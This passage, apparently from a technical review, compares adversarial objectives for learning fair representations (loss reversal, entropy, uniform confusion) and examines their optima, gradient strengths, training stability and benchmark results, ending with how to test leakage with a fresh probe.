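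0.33 · ln 0.33 + 0.17 · ln 0.17 + 0.5 · ln 0.5 = −1.014

The log-likelihood of the uniform prediction is ln(1/3) = −1.099. Loss reversal trains the encoder to lower the log-likelihood, so it also favours the uniform prediction, and the margin equals the difference in entropy.

The argument is stronger when the adversary is not calibrated. If it gives 2% to the true group of someone in a two-group problem, its loss is 3.9 nats, which is a great success under loss reversal. The entropy of its prediction is only 0.098 nats, close to the minimum. Entropy is the better measure here because reliably wrong predictions reveal as much as reliably right ones, since a probe need only swap the two answers. Roy and Boddeti make this point about training that has not reached equilibrium, which probably describes most real training.

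### The same objective at the best response

For a fixed encoder, the adversary's best response is to output the true shares p(s|z), as the previous section showed. Roy and Boddeti also prove this, then derive what each encoder minimises once the adversary has responded. With loss reversal, the encoder minimises the average of ln q(s|z) over people and their true groups. With the entropy objective, it minimises the average of Σ_s q(s|z) · ln q(s|z) over people. They interpret these as different because the loss-reversal expression involves only the true group.

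The difference disappears on averaging. Among people with features z, a share p(s|z) belongs to group s, so the average of ln q(s|z) over their true groups is Σ_s p(s|z) · ln q(s|z). With q = p, both expressions become

Σ_s p(s|z) · ln p(s|z)

and the average of this over z is −H(S|Z). Up to the constant λ · ln m, then, both methods give the encoder the problem from the previous section, which is to minimise H(Y|Z) − λ · H(S|Z). The same encoder is optimal for the same λ. In the invented population of 1,000 people, the entropy objective would also need a λ above about 9 before the equal-rate prediction beat the true label. If one method does better than the other in practice, the reason must lie in how training gets there, and not in what it aims at.

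With a best-response adversary, the uniform confusion loss is the average over z of −Σ_s (1/m) · ln p(s|z). This differs from H(S|Z), but it is lowest when Z is independent of S, which is also when H(S|Z) is highest. When Z leaks little about S, the two are almost equally far from their optimal values. With Z = Y in the invented population, for example, the confusion loss is 0.035 nats above its minimum and the entropy is 0.032 nats below its maximum.

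### Which gradient is exact?

Each encoder step holds the adversary fixed, although the adversary will adapt afterwards. With loss reversal, the gradient of L_S computed this way is still the exact gradient of H(S|Z) when the adversary is at its best response. The adversary's weights then minimise L_S, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on L_S. This is an instance of the envelope theorem, a standard result about how the value of an optimum changes.

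The adversary does not optimise the entropy of its own predictions, so when it adapts to a change in the encoder, that entropy changes to first order. A gradient that treats the adversary as fixed omits this effect, so it is not the gradient of H(S|Z).

A small example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose two groups are the same size and the input x is either 1 or −1. Group 1 makes up 75% of the people with x = 1 and 25% of those with x = −1. The encoder computes z = w·x, where w is its only weight. As long as w is not zero, z carries the same information about the group S as x does, so H(S|Z) stays at 0.562 nats and its gradient with respect to w is zero.

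When w = 1 and the adversary is the best possible, it assigns a 75% probability of being in group 1 to everyone with x = 1. Under loss reversal, each of these people in group 1 therefore pulls w down with strength 0.25, and each one in group 0 pulls it up with strength 0.75. Group 1 has three times as many people at x = 1, so the pulls cancel. The same happens at x = −1, so the gradient is zero, as it should be.

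Under the entropy objective, each person's contribution to the gradient reduces w. Halving w with the adversary fixed raises the entropy of the predictions from 0.562 to 0.657 nats. The adversary then doubles its own weight, which returns the entropy to 0.562, so the encoder has hidden nothing.

The encoder's entropy term doesn't use the label S, so it cannot distinguish between two people with the same features. It pushes both in the same direction, towards the point where the adversary is unsure. Loss reversal pushes members of the two groups in opposite directions. The net effect, and so the fall in leakage, comes from whatever other inputs let the encoder move them separately.

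The entropy step can still be useful. If the features also contain random noise, as in one of the variants below, shrinking the part the adversary relies on does hide S. Even in the example, S is hidden once w reaches exactly zero. A steady pull in one direction may also help training converge, though that is a separate question from whether the gradient is exact.

### How hard each objective pushes

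The objectives also differ in the strength of their gradients. With two groups, the adversary's output is a single number u, the logit, and its probability for group 1 is σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). For a person whose true group is 1, the three objectives push u down with these strengths:

loss reversal: 1 − σ(u)

entropy: u · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u))

uniform confusion: σ(u) − ½ = ½ · tanh(u/2)

A negative value means that the objective pushes u back up.

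| Logit u | Probability for the true group | Loss reversal | Entropy | Uniform confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.119 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.881 | −0.210 | −0.381 |
| −4 | 2% | 0.982 | −0.071 | −0.482 |

At u = 4 the adversary is confident and right, which is when the encoder most needs a strong gradient, but loss reversal provides hardly any. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the adversary learns quickly early in training, after which the reversed gradient vanishes. The entropy gradient is four times as large at u = 4, but it vanishes too. It peaks at 0.224, when the adversary gives the true group a probability of about 82%, and falls to 0.003 by u = 8. Only the uniform confusion loss keeps a strong gradient, which approaches one half as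 u grows. An encoder that faces a strong adversary from the start would therefore probably do better with uniform confusion than with either of the other two.

At u = 0 the entropy and confusion gradients are zero, but the loss-reversal gradient has magnitude 0.5 and grows once the adversary is wrong. If the adversary is calibrated, the people at u = 0 are split evenly between the two groups, whose gradients have opposite signs. These gradients cancel on average, but rarely exactly in a batch of 64 people.

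Tzeng and colleagues (2017) also consider a fourth option, common in image generation, of training the encoder with the groups' labels swapped. The push for our person is then σ(u), or 0.982 at u = 4, so the gradient no longer vanishes. But they warn that training will oscillate if the features of both groups can change, because the adversary can respond to a successful encoder by flipping the sign of its prediction. They give this as the reason for the confusion loss, which doesn't reward the encoder for going past u = 0. Their method could use swapped labels safely because it kept the features of one domain fixed. Fair encoders normally change the features of every group, so the warning applies to them.

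### Unequal groups

The discussion so far has assumed that an adversary makes a uniform prediction when it learns nothing from Z, which is true only if the groups are equally large. If 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to the other, such an adversary does best by predicting 90/10 for everyone. This prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for a uniform prediction. An adversary that predicted 50/50 for everyone would have a loss of 0.693 nats, and could reduce it to 0.325 by learning the group sizes, without using Z.

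Corollary 1.1 in Roy and Boddeti's paper concerns the case where S and Y are independent. It states that the optimal encoder then induces a uniform prediction over the groups. To prove this, they maximise the entropy over the adversary's probabilities, with no constraint except that they must be non-negative and sum to 1. But their own Theorem 1 says that the adversary's probabilities are the true shares p(s|z), and the average of the true shares over all people has to equal the group sizes:

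Σ_z P(Z = z) · p(s|z) = P(S = s)

No encoder can change the right-hand side. If the groups differ in size, a uniform prediction for everyone violates this equation, so the corollary can hold only when the groups are equally large. On the Adult data, the highest possible average entropy is 0.627 nats, below the 0.693 nats of a uniform prediction.

A uniform prediction for one person can even be a sign of leakage. In the 90/10 population, if a calibrated adversary predicts 50/50 for someone, that person is five times as likely as the average person to belong to the smaller group.

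The wrong target doesn't matter with a best-response adversary. The average of KL(q ‖ U) is then I(S;Z) + ln m − H(S), and the last two terms are constant, so the best encoder still makes Z independent of S. In training, however, the encoder treats the adversary as fixed. Suppose S is already well hidden and the adversary predicts close to 90/10 for everyone. The entropy gradient still pushes every person's logit towards zero with strength 0.198, and the confusion loss does so with strength 0.4, whereas under loss reversal the pushes from the two groups cancel. None of these pushes would reach the encoder if the adversary's output were perfectly flat in Z, but a real adversary always has some slope left over from earlier training. The encoder therefore keeps moving features, which doesn't improve fairness and may increase L_Y.

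The group proportions in the training data, π, are a sounder target than the uniform distribution U, so the encoder can minimise KL(q ‖ π) instead of KL(q ‖ U). With a best-response adversary, the average of KL(q ‖ π) is exactly I(S;Z), where S is the group. For two groups, its gradient is zero when the adversary predicts π. The two objectives are the same when the groups are equal in size, because π is then uniform.

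Another fix keeps the uniform target and changes the adversary. In 2018 Alvi and colleagues weighted each class's loss by the inverse of its frequency to deal with imbalance in their training data. An adversary trained this way behaves as if the groups were equally large, so a 50/50 prediction does mean that it has learned nothing. The uniform target is therefore consistent with the weighted adversary, and the combination has the same advantage as the balanced losses in the previous section.

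In methods that aim for equalised odds, the adversary also receives Y, so the right target is the group proportions among people with the same Y. In the invented population, the groups are equally large overall, but 75% of the people with a positive label belong to group A, so a uniform target would be wrong for them.

### Entropy combined with reversal

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, started instead from mutual information and arrived at an entropy term. They studied bias that is present in the training data but absent when the model is used. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own typical colour in training, then tested on digits with random colours. Here S is the colour, and they took its label from the image itself.

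Their derivation starts by writing I(S;Z) as H(S) − H(S|Z) and dropping the constant H(S). The remaining term depends on the unknown distribution p(s|z), which they replace with the output q of an auxiliary network, the adversary, under the constraint that q equals p. They then relax this constraint into a penalty on the divergence between p and q, and replace the penalty with the adversary's cross-entropy loss, L_S. Training the adversary to predict S is enough to bring q close to p.

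At this point they have the entropy objective. They add loss reversal on top, on the intuition that the encoder should also make S hard to predict directly:

min (encoder, classifier) max (adversary) L_Y − λ · H(q) − μ · L_S

According to the text, the adversary stays fixed while the entropy term is in use, so it does not lower H(q), although the formula read literally would have it lower both H(q) and L_S.

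When the reversal and entropy terms are combined, the total push for a person whose true group is 1 is (1 − σ(u)) · (μ + λ · u · σ(u)). The two terms reinforce each other when the adversary is confident and right. When it is wrong, the entropy term pulls the logit back to zero while the reversal term drives it further away. Because u · σ(u) never falls below about −0.28, the entropy term can stop the reversal only if λ is more than about 3.6 times μ. With equal weights, the encoder is still pushed to make the adversary confidently wrong, but less strongly.

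### Entropy without any group labels

The adversary needs labels of S, although the encoder's entropy term does not. Wang (2022) tried to avoid using S altogether in *Learning Fair Representations Without Demographics*, a master's thesis that Boddeti supervised. The method has no adversary. It is meant to keep only the information needed to predict Y and randomise the rest, so that the features don't encode attributes unrelated to Y.

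One of the two losses evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and predicts dog 55%, cat 40% and car 5%. The high probability for cat reveals that the picture shows an animal, which might be the sensitive attribute. The loss pushes the prediction towards dog 55%, cat 22.5% and car 22.5%. The other loss pushes the features of each target class towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), because this has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance.

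The loss on wrong answers has no effect when Y has only two values, because there is only one wrong answer, so its probability is already "even" and the loss is always zero. Wang's derivation has a factor of 2 − K, where K is the number of target classes, and this is zero for K = 2. Both datasets in the thesis, Adult and COMPAS, have two target classes. Yet Wang reports that on COMPAS this loss alone raised the worst-off group's AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.674 to 0.693. That improvement must come from something else, such as tuning or chance.

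The Gaussian loss acts on the features but does not guarantee that they hide S. A feature can follow an exact Gaussian distribution with everyone in group 0 below the mean and everyone in group 1 above it. If S is related to Y, as it is in most fairness problems, even features that contain only information about Y will reveal some information about S.

### Two halves with orthogonal means

*Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, which later papers call ODR, that splits the features into a target half for predicting Y and a residual half that holds information about S. Only the target half is meant for use afterwards. For each person, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each half, then draws a random value from the distribution they define.

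Training minimises four losses together:

- the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts Y from the target half;
- the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts S from the residual half;
- KL(q ‖ U), where q is the output of the same S classifier when it receives the target half;
- the divergence between each half's distribution and a fixed Gaussian, called a prior.

The orthogonality comes from the priors. In two dimensions, the prior for the target half has mean (1, 0) and the prior for the residual half has mean (0, 1), so the two means are at right angles.

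Despite the entropy term, this is not adversarial training. The S classifier learns to predict S only from the residual half, so its entropy on the target half is not an estimate of H(S|Z). The entropy term also changes the classifier's own weights, because the algorithm updates all the weights to lower the sum of the losses. The classifier's entropy on the target half can therefore rise without any change to the features. The priors make this easier by putting the two halves in different regions, since one classifier can be accurate in one region and have high entropy in the other.

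Orthogonal means do not make the two halves of the representation independent either, as Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge. The means are the same for everyone, so they don't indicate how much either half reveals about a particular person.

The divergence from the prior may account for much of the reduction in leakage. Averaged over people, it is at least as large as the mutual information between the inputs and the target half of the features, which is at least I(S;Z). Keeping it small therefore limits everything the target half can contain, including S. This fits the paper's sensitivity analysis on Adult, where leakage depended more on the weight of the prior term than on the weight of the entropy term. But on four of the five datasets, neither term alone did noticeably better than training the two classifiers side by side, so the entropy term seems to contribute something, even if not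 for the reason the design suggests.

### Focal entropy

If S has many values, making the adversary equally unsure about all of them may be a poor goal. A face could belong to any of thousands of people, for example, but most of them look very different from it. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, argue that an adversary should be confused mainly between classes that are easy to mix up. Their method also splits the features into two halves, but it trains separate adversaries on the two halves, after a warm-up phase without adversaries.

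For each input, the method divides the N classes of S into a small set of N_s similar ones and a large set of N_d dissimilar ones. The similar ones come from label information or from the scores of another model, so the encoder's term may no longer be label-free. The target distribution then replaces U:

each similar class: N_d / (N_s · N)

each dissimilar class: N_s / (N_d · N)

With 5 similar classes out of 100, each similar class gets 19% and each dissimilar class 0.05%, so the similar set gets 95% in total. This contradicts the paper's description, in which the two sets share the probability equally. An equal split would give each similar class 10%. A faster version maximises the entropy within each set separately, which does not determine how the probability is split between the sets.

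A target like this is designed to permit some leakage. If a calibrated adversary matched it, the best guess of a person's class would be right 19% of the time, against 1% for a blind guess. If the classes were identities in a photograph collection, the features would hide which of 16 similar people someone is, but still reveal that the person is one of the 16.

On the image benchmark that Klein and Nabi use, however, the focal target makes sense. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five, and the task is to predict the superclass while hiding the class. Features that reveal the superclass narrow the class down to five, so a calibrated adversary has to give each of those five a probability of about 20%. A uniform target of 1% for every class therefore conflicts with the task. If the five similar classes are the members of the superclass, the focal target gives each of them 19%,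 which nearly matches the distribution of S given Y. This may be why plain entropy reduced target accuracy more at the same leakage in the paper's ablation.

Focal entropy has no advantage over ordinary entropy for an attribute with few groups, such as gender. On their datasets with only a few groups, Klein and Nabi treat every group as similar, which makes the two objectives identical.

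## Which objective trains more stably?

Loss reversal and the entropy objective share the same optimum, so they can differ only in the path that training takes. Roy and Boddeti argued in 2019 that loss reversal can circle around the solution while the entropy objective converges to it. Their argument holds in a simple game, though not quite in the one they chose. Most of the evidence from real data concerns loss reversal. It shows that loss reversal often trains erratically, but not that the entropy objective is steadier.

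### Why the game can fail to settle

Ordinary training lowers one fixed loss. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers it a little, so the loss eventually levels off. Adversarial training has no single fixed loss to lower, because each update to the encoder changes the adversary's problem and vice versa.

Proving that a good equilibrium exists does not show that training will reach it. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, states that conditional adversarial training converges to features that are independent of S given Y. Its proof derives the adversary's best response and then the best encoder against it, which identifies the equilibrium but does not describe how training gets there. For evidence of convergence, the paper relies on its own experiments.

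Two numbers are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that everyone in group 1 has the feature z = d and everyone in group 0 has z = −d, and that the encoder can change d. It hides S only when d = 0. The adversary has one weight v, and its logit is v·z, so its loss is ln(1 + e^(−vd)) for everyone. Under loss reversal with λ = 1 and very small steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

d: −v · σ(−vd)

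v: +d · σ(−vd)

The first rate lowers d² exactly as fast as the second raises v², so d² + v² never changes and the pair moves around a circle. It never stops, because σ is never zero. Starting from d = 1 and v = 0, one turn looks like this:

| Point on the circle | d | v | State of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | Groups far apart, adversary guesses 50/50 |
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1 | Groups identical, adversary's weight at its largest |
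| Half turn | −1 | 0 | Groups far apart on swapped sides, adversary guesses 50/50 |
| Three-quarter turn | 0 | −1 | Groups identical, adversary's weight reversed |

At the quarter turn, d is zero and the encoder has hidden S completely. But the encoder's gradient depends on v, which is now at its largest, so d moves past zero. For a while the adversary predicts S incorrectly for everyone. Its high loss looks like success, but reversing its predictions would reveal S just as well. The adversary then recovers by changing the sign of v.

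Larger steps make this worse. If both players update at once, as they do with gradient reversal, every step lands slightly outside the circle. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a small circle, the radius grows by about 17% per revolution. If the players take turns updating, the path stays near a closed curve but still gets no closer to the centre.

Under the entropy objective the adversary's rule is the same, but d changes at the rate

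−d · v² · σ(vd) · σ(−vd)

This points towards zero whatever the sign of v. With small steps, d shrinks without crossing zero, and v levels off. The uniform confusion loss has the same property. This game therefore supports Roy and Boddeti's claim.

However, at any finite time d is small but not zero, so a probe that multiplies the features by a large enough number can still separate the groups perfectly. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) tested features from two adversarial methods on Adult, one of them Roy and Boddeti's. Classifiers could not predict the sensitive attribute from the raw features, but the same classifiers could after each feature was scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training can therefore settle because the adversary no longer detects the sensitive attribute, even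 though the features still encode it.

Stability also depends on how quickly the two networks learn relative to each other. If the adversary learns too slowly, the encoder receives a large gradient in an uninformative direction, while an adversary that learns too quickly causes the vanishing gradient described in the previous section.

### Roy and Boddeti's toy game

The game in the 2019 paper has one weight each for the encoder (w₁), the adversary (w₂) and the classifier (w₃). Its four examples all have the input x = 1 and cover every combination of Y and S. If w₃ = 0, the target has no effect on any update, which leaves a game between the encoder and the adversary.

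The adversary's logit is u = w₁·w₂. Half the examples have S = 1 and a loss of ln(1 + e^(−u)), and the other half have S = 0 and a loss of ln(1 + e^u). The average is

L_S = ln 2 + ln cosh(u/2)

which is lowest at u = 0, a 50/50 prediction. Since the input is the same for everyone, there is nothing to hide, and the game tests only how the weights move. With λ = 1, they change at these rates:

w₁ under loss reversal: +½ · tanh(u/2) · w₂

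w₁ under entropy: −u · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · w₂

w₂ under either: −½ · tanh(u/2) · w₁

All of these are zero whenever u = 0, so every point with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is stationary, but the paper lists only the origin.

Under loss reversal, w₁² + w₂² stays constant, so the weights again move along a circle. But here tanh(u/2) has the same sign as u, so their direction reverses from one quadrant to the next. In each quadrant w₁ moves away from zero and w₂ towards it, and the weights stop when w₂ reaches zero, after at most a quarter of a circle.

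Under entropy both weights shrink. Near the origin, they shrink in such a way that w₁² − w₂² stays constant, and the path ends on one of the axes. The paper's plots cover weights between −0.01 and 0.01. For three starting points in that range, the equations give:

| Start (w₁, w₂) | End under loss reversal | End under entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.010, 0.006) | (0.0117, 0) | (0.008, 0) |
| (0.006, 0.010) | (0.0117, 0) | (0, 0.008) |
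| (0.010, 0.010) | (0.0141, 0) | (0, 0) |

Roy and Boddeti describe their streamline plots differently, saying that loss reversal rotates around the stationary point without converging, while entropy converges to it. The description of rotation may come from the quarter circles in the four quadrants, which look like full circles if one overlooks the arrows. They are right that loss reversal does not reach the origin, but entropy reaches it only from starting points where the two weights are equal in size. Under both objectives, the adversary ends up predicting 50/50, which is the correct answer in this game.

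Streamlines also show direction but not speed. Near the end of the loss-reversal path from the first starting point, w₂ takes roughly 20,000 units of time to halve, or 20 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

Finite steps bring back some of the trouble. When both weights update at once under loss reversal, each step multiplies w₁² + w₂² by 1 + η²·tanh²(u/2)/4, where η is the learning rate, so the sum grows. Usually the growth dies out as u approaches zero. But if η·w₁² exceeds 8, each correction to w₂ overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. Starting from (2, 2) with a learning rate of 1, the first five steps are:

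| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Adversary's probability for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 2.96 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 2 | 3.44 | −0.31 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.51 | 0.53 | 87% |
| 4 | 3.71 | −0.76 | 6% |
| 5 | 4.04 | 0.89 | 97% |

The adversary's prediction flips at every step from the second onwards, and the swings get wider. But a learning rate of 1 is unusually high. With 64 features of unit size in place of w₁, the threshold would be a learning rate of 1/8, still far above typical values. The circling in the game with d and v is probably the more relevant danger, since it happens at any learning rate.

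The paper also relies on a standard stability test based on the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each weight's update responds to a small change in any weight. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small disturbances near an equilibrium die out, and if any has a positive real part, some disturbances grow. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive, but the paper's Theorem 2 counts that case as unstable.

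Near the origin, every update is a product of three small weights, so the Jacobian there is zero for both objectives and its eigenvalues cannot show whether either is stable. Taken literally, Theorem 2 would imply that the entropy version is unstable at the point it converges to in the paper's plots. The eigenvalue test is also inconclusive for the game with d and v, where the eigenvalues under loss reversal are ±i/2. In both games, the conserved quantities determine the path.

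The result also depends on the form of the adversary. Roy and Boddeti found that both objectives converged when they replaced the adversary's logit with z² plus a constant.

### Loss reversal on real data

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets for the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), which compares methods that build fairness into training. For most methods, a larger trade-off weight reliably gave a smaller gap between groups. The exception was adversarial debiasing with an adversary on the model's predictions. Its results were scattered across plots of accuracy against fairness with no consistent trade-off, and changing the weight did not control them.

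The weights ranged from 0.2 to 4, which may have been too low, since Edwards and Storkey had tried values up to 50 in 2015. But if low weights were the only problem, the results would have clustered near those of ordinary training instead of scattering.

LAFTR also uses an adversary, but its fairness was the steadiest during training of any method in the benchmark. Its adversary takes the features as input instead of the predictions, its loss weights each group equally, and it also trains a decoder to reconstruct the input. The benchmark does not show which of these differences matters.

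Nor is all the variation due to adversaries. The training curves on tables and images showed a much larger standard deviation for fairness than for accuracy across methods generally. Ordinary training has this problem as well, as ten runs with different data splits and random seeds show:

| Data and sensitive attribute | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.35 ± 0.34 | 16.67 ± 0.69 |
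| COMPAS, gender | 67.07 ± 0.80 | 13.43 ± 2.48 |
| German credit, gender | 75.42 ± 2.03 | 7.36 ± 4.35 |

The German credit dataset has only 1,000 records, so a method could seem to halve the fairness gap by luck. The pattern reversed on comments labelled for toxicity, where accuracy was unstable during training and fairness was relatively steady for most methods.

More specific numbers come from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a paper that proposes a fairness penalty of its own. On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, they report:

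| Method | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap (points) | Gap in true-positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Direct parity penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |

The direct penalty adds the difference between the groups' average predictions to the loss. It lowered accuracy by about three points and nearly closed the parity gap. Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by four points and left the average gap unchanged. The gap's standard deviation across runs was eight times that of ordinary training, so the adversary was affecting the model, but it narrowed the gap in some runs and widened it in others.

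These results call for some caution. If they come from ten runs, as in the paper's main comparison, the average gap of 16.3 points is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way. The direct penalty also did worse than adversarial debiasing on true-positive rates, which the penalty does not target. Liu and colleagues also had an interest in strong results for their own penalty, but not for the adversarial baseline. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier benchmark and suggests that a good result from one adversarial run is a poor guide to the result of the next.

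Some published runs look stable. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) trained an encoder by loss reversal to predict age while hiding other attributes. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, whereas without adversarial training it fell sharply. The paper takes this as a sign that the encoder had suppressed the attributes. However, an adversary that had stopped learning would also produce a level loss, so the curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

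### The entropy objective on real data

There is less evidence on the stability of the entropy objective, and it does not clearly favour that objective. Roy and Boddeti repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 images five times, which could have measured the objective's stability, but they kept only the results that no other result beat on both target accuracy and leakage. This discards failed runs, so an erratic method can look as good as a reliable one.

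Klein and Nabi tracked accuracy during training and found that it oscillated repeatedly with the standard entropy objective but converged fairly smoothly with their focal version. They attribute the oscillations to trivial solutions and shortcuts. Although they were testing their own method, their results show that the steady convergence of the simple games need not carry over to deep networks. One reason may be the conflict between a uniform target and the task, described earlier for data with many classes.

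*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) describes Roy and Boddeti's method as one of several adversarial approaches and says that adversarial learning is known for unstable convergence. This is a general reason to avoid an adversary, not a measurement of the entropy objective. A fairer test would train the same networks on the same data with each objective, using ten or more seeds, and report the spread of the probe's accuracy after scaling the features.

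### Ways to steady the game

Gradient reversal is the most common remedy for unstable training and probably the least effective. Han and colleagues chose it for better stability, but their adversarial results were still scattered. In the game with d and v, its simultaneous updates turn the circle into an outward spiral.

A warm-up trains the classifier and the adversary before the encoder starts to respond to the adversary, so the adversary has learned something by the time it influences the encoder. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains the two separately at first, then adjusts λ as debiasing proceeds. The groups' predictions overlapped more after the whole procedure, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the warm-up. The paper also stresses that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, has a large effect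 on convergence.

Another approach is to train the adversary for several steps per encoder step. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes training the adversary to convergence before each encoder step as one way to stabilise adversarial training. This is slow, and because of the vanishing gradient it suits loss reversal less well than the uniform confusion loss, which Alvi and colleagues used it with.

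The same 2020 paper warns that an encoder may learn to fool one adversary without removing the information. Its experiments on celebrity photographs used an ensemble of ten adversaries and re-initialised them at random with a probability of 0.33. An encoding that fools one adversary is less likely to fool ten, and a re-initialised adversary has not adapted to the encoder's earlier changes.

The best measurement of a remedy's effect on spread comes from Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*. Dampening measures how much better the adversary does than guessing the commonest group in the batch:

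δ = max(0, accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

If guessing is correct 50% of the time and the adversary is correct 60% of the time, δ is 0.2. When δ is low, the encoder's adversarial term shrinks, which gives a weak adversary time to learn. When δ is high, the adversary nearly stops updating, which lets the encoder catch up. Stacking, which Knobbout took from earlier work, freezes the trained encoder, adds a new one on top and repeats the training.

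Knobbout tested the method on 25,000 film reviews, each turned into 512 numbers by a pretrained language model. The task was to hide whether a review was positive, with ALFR, the method of Edwards and Storkey, as the baseline. The table gives the accuracy of new probes over ten repeats, where 50% is chance:

| Training | Linear probe (%) | Neural network probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 79 ± 1 | 81 ± 0 |
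| ALFR, linear adversary | 62 ± 14 | 65 ± 13 |
| ALFR, neural network adversary | 68 ± 12 | 69 ± 12 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 58 ± 3 | 61 ± 4 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53 ± 3 | 53 ± 3 |

Dampening alone reduced the spread from 12–14 points to 3–4. Training against the weaker, linear adversary also hid sentiment better than training against the neural network. Knobbout attributes this to the linear adversary's faster convergence, which gave the encoder a more informative signal after each turn.

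Results were worse on handwritten digits, where the task was to hide whether a digit was an 8. With dampening and a single encoder, a neural network probe was right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for ALFR, 99% with no adversary and 90% for guessing. Stacking three encoders lowered the probe's accuracy to 93%. Dampening seems to make training more predictable, but most of the drop in probe accuracy on this task came from stacking.

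The game with d and v suggests a simpler remedy, weight decay, which penalises large adversary weights. Adding 0.05·v² to the adversary's loss turns the circle into an inward spiral that loses nearly half its radius per turn, provided the learning rate is small. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained without weight decay, while Roy and Boddeti used it in their image experiments. Some of the instability in the two benchmarks may therefore come from the lack of weight decay, though a game with two weights is weak evidence about deep networks.

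Han and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate in stages, and stopping once it was very small, gave stable fairness measures at the end of training. However, if adversarial training cycles instead of converging, a shrinking learning rate freezes the weights wherever they happen to be, so different seeds would stop at different fairness gaps even if each run's curve is flat at the end.

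*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (2026) changes the algorithm itself. It calls the usual way of combining the two gradients a heuristic, and instead writes adversarial debiasing as a minimax problem with an explicit constraint and solves that directly. One of its tests on Adult uses logistic regression, which makes the problem convex for one player and concave for the other, and so much easier to solve than a game between deep networks.

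### Training without an adversary

Circling requires two players, so another option is to replace the adversary with a formula. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence directly from a batch of N people. One N×N table, K, holds the similarity between every two people's predictions, and another, L, the similarity between their group labels. With H as the matrix that subtracts the row and column averages,

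HSIC = (1/N²) · trace(K · H · L · H)

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is high when people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group. The model minimises L_Y + λ · HSIC, which is an ordinary loss.

The differences HSIC can detect depend on its similarity function, or kernel. If similarity is the product of two numbers, HSIC is the squared covariance, which is zero in the earlier example where Z is always 0 in one group and −1 or 1 with equal chances in the other. A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, does detect that difference. HSIC had the best overall trade-off in Han and colleagues' benchmark, particularly on tabular data, but did relatively worse on images.

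*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) keeps a network that predicts the group but drops the adversarial training, so the network's loss never reaches the encoder. Instead, the method gives less weight to training examples whose group the network predicts confidently. With the BERT language model on tweets, this cut the average gap in true-positive rates between writers of two dialects from 0.267 to 0.124, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%.

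Penalties computed from a formula also have sensitive settings. Liu and colleagues' penalty uses a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth sets how far apart two predictions can be and still count as similar. In their main comparison on Adult, the penalty gives a parity gap of 2.4 points at 83.3% accuracy. In a separate test of seven bandwidths, the two smallest reduced accuracy to 24.8%, about the same as predicting a high income for everyone. The other five kept accuracy between 77% and 86%, but with parity gaps of 12.8 to 22.2 points. At the bandwidth Liu and colleagues recommend, the gap was 20.3 points, larger than under ordinary training.

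## How can one tell whether the attribute is gone?

Even when adversarial training stabilises, the encoder may have hidden S only from the adversary it trained with. A near-chance score from that adversary therefore does not prove that S is gone, because the adversary may only have fallen behind the encoder, as it did in the game with d and v.

The standard test uses a probe, a new classifier that never influenced the encoder:

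1. Finish training and freeze the encoder.
2. Run labelled records through it, and store each person's features Z and group S.
3. Train the probe from scratch to predict S from Z.
4. Score the probe on records that it has not seen, and ideally that the encoder has not seen either.

The probe has an easier job than the adversary had, because the features no longer change while it learns.

### The adversary's score against a later probe

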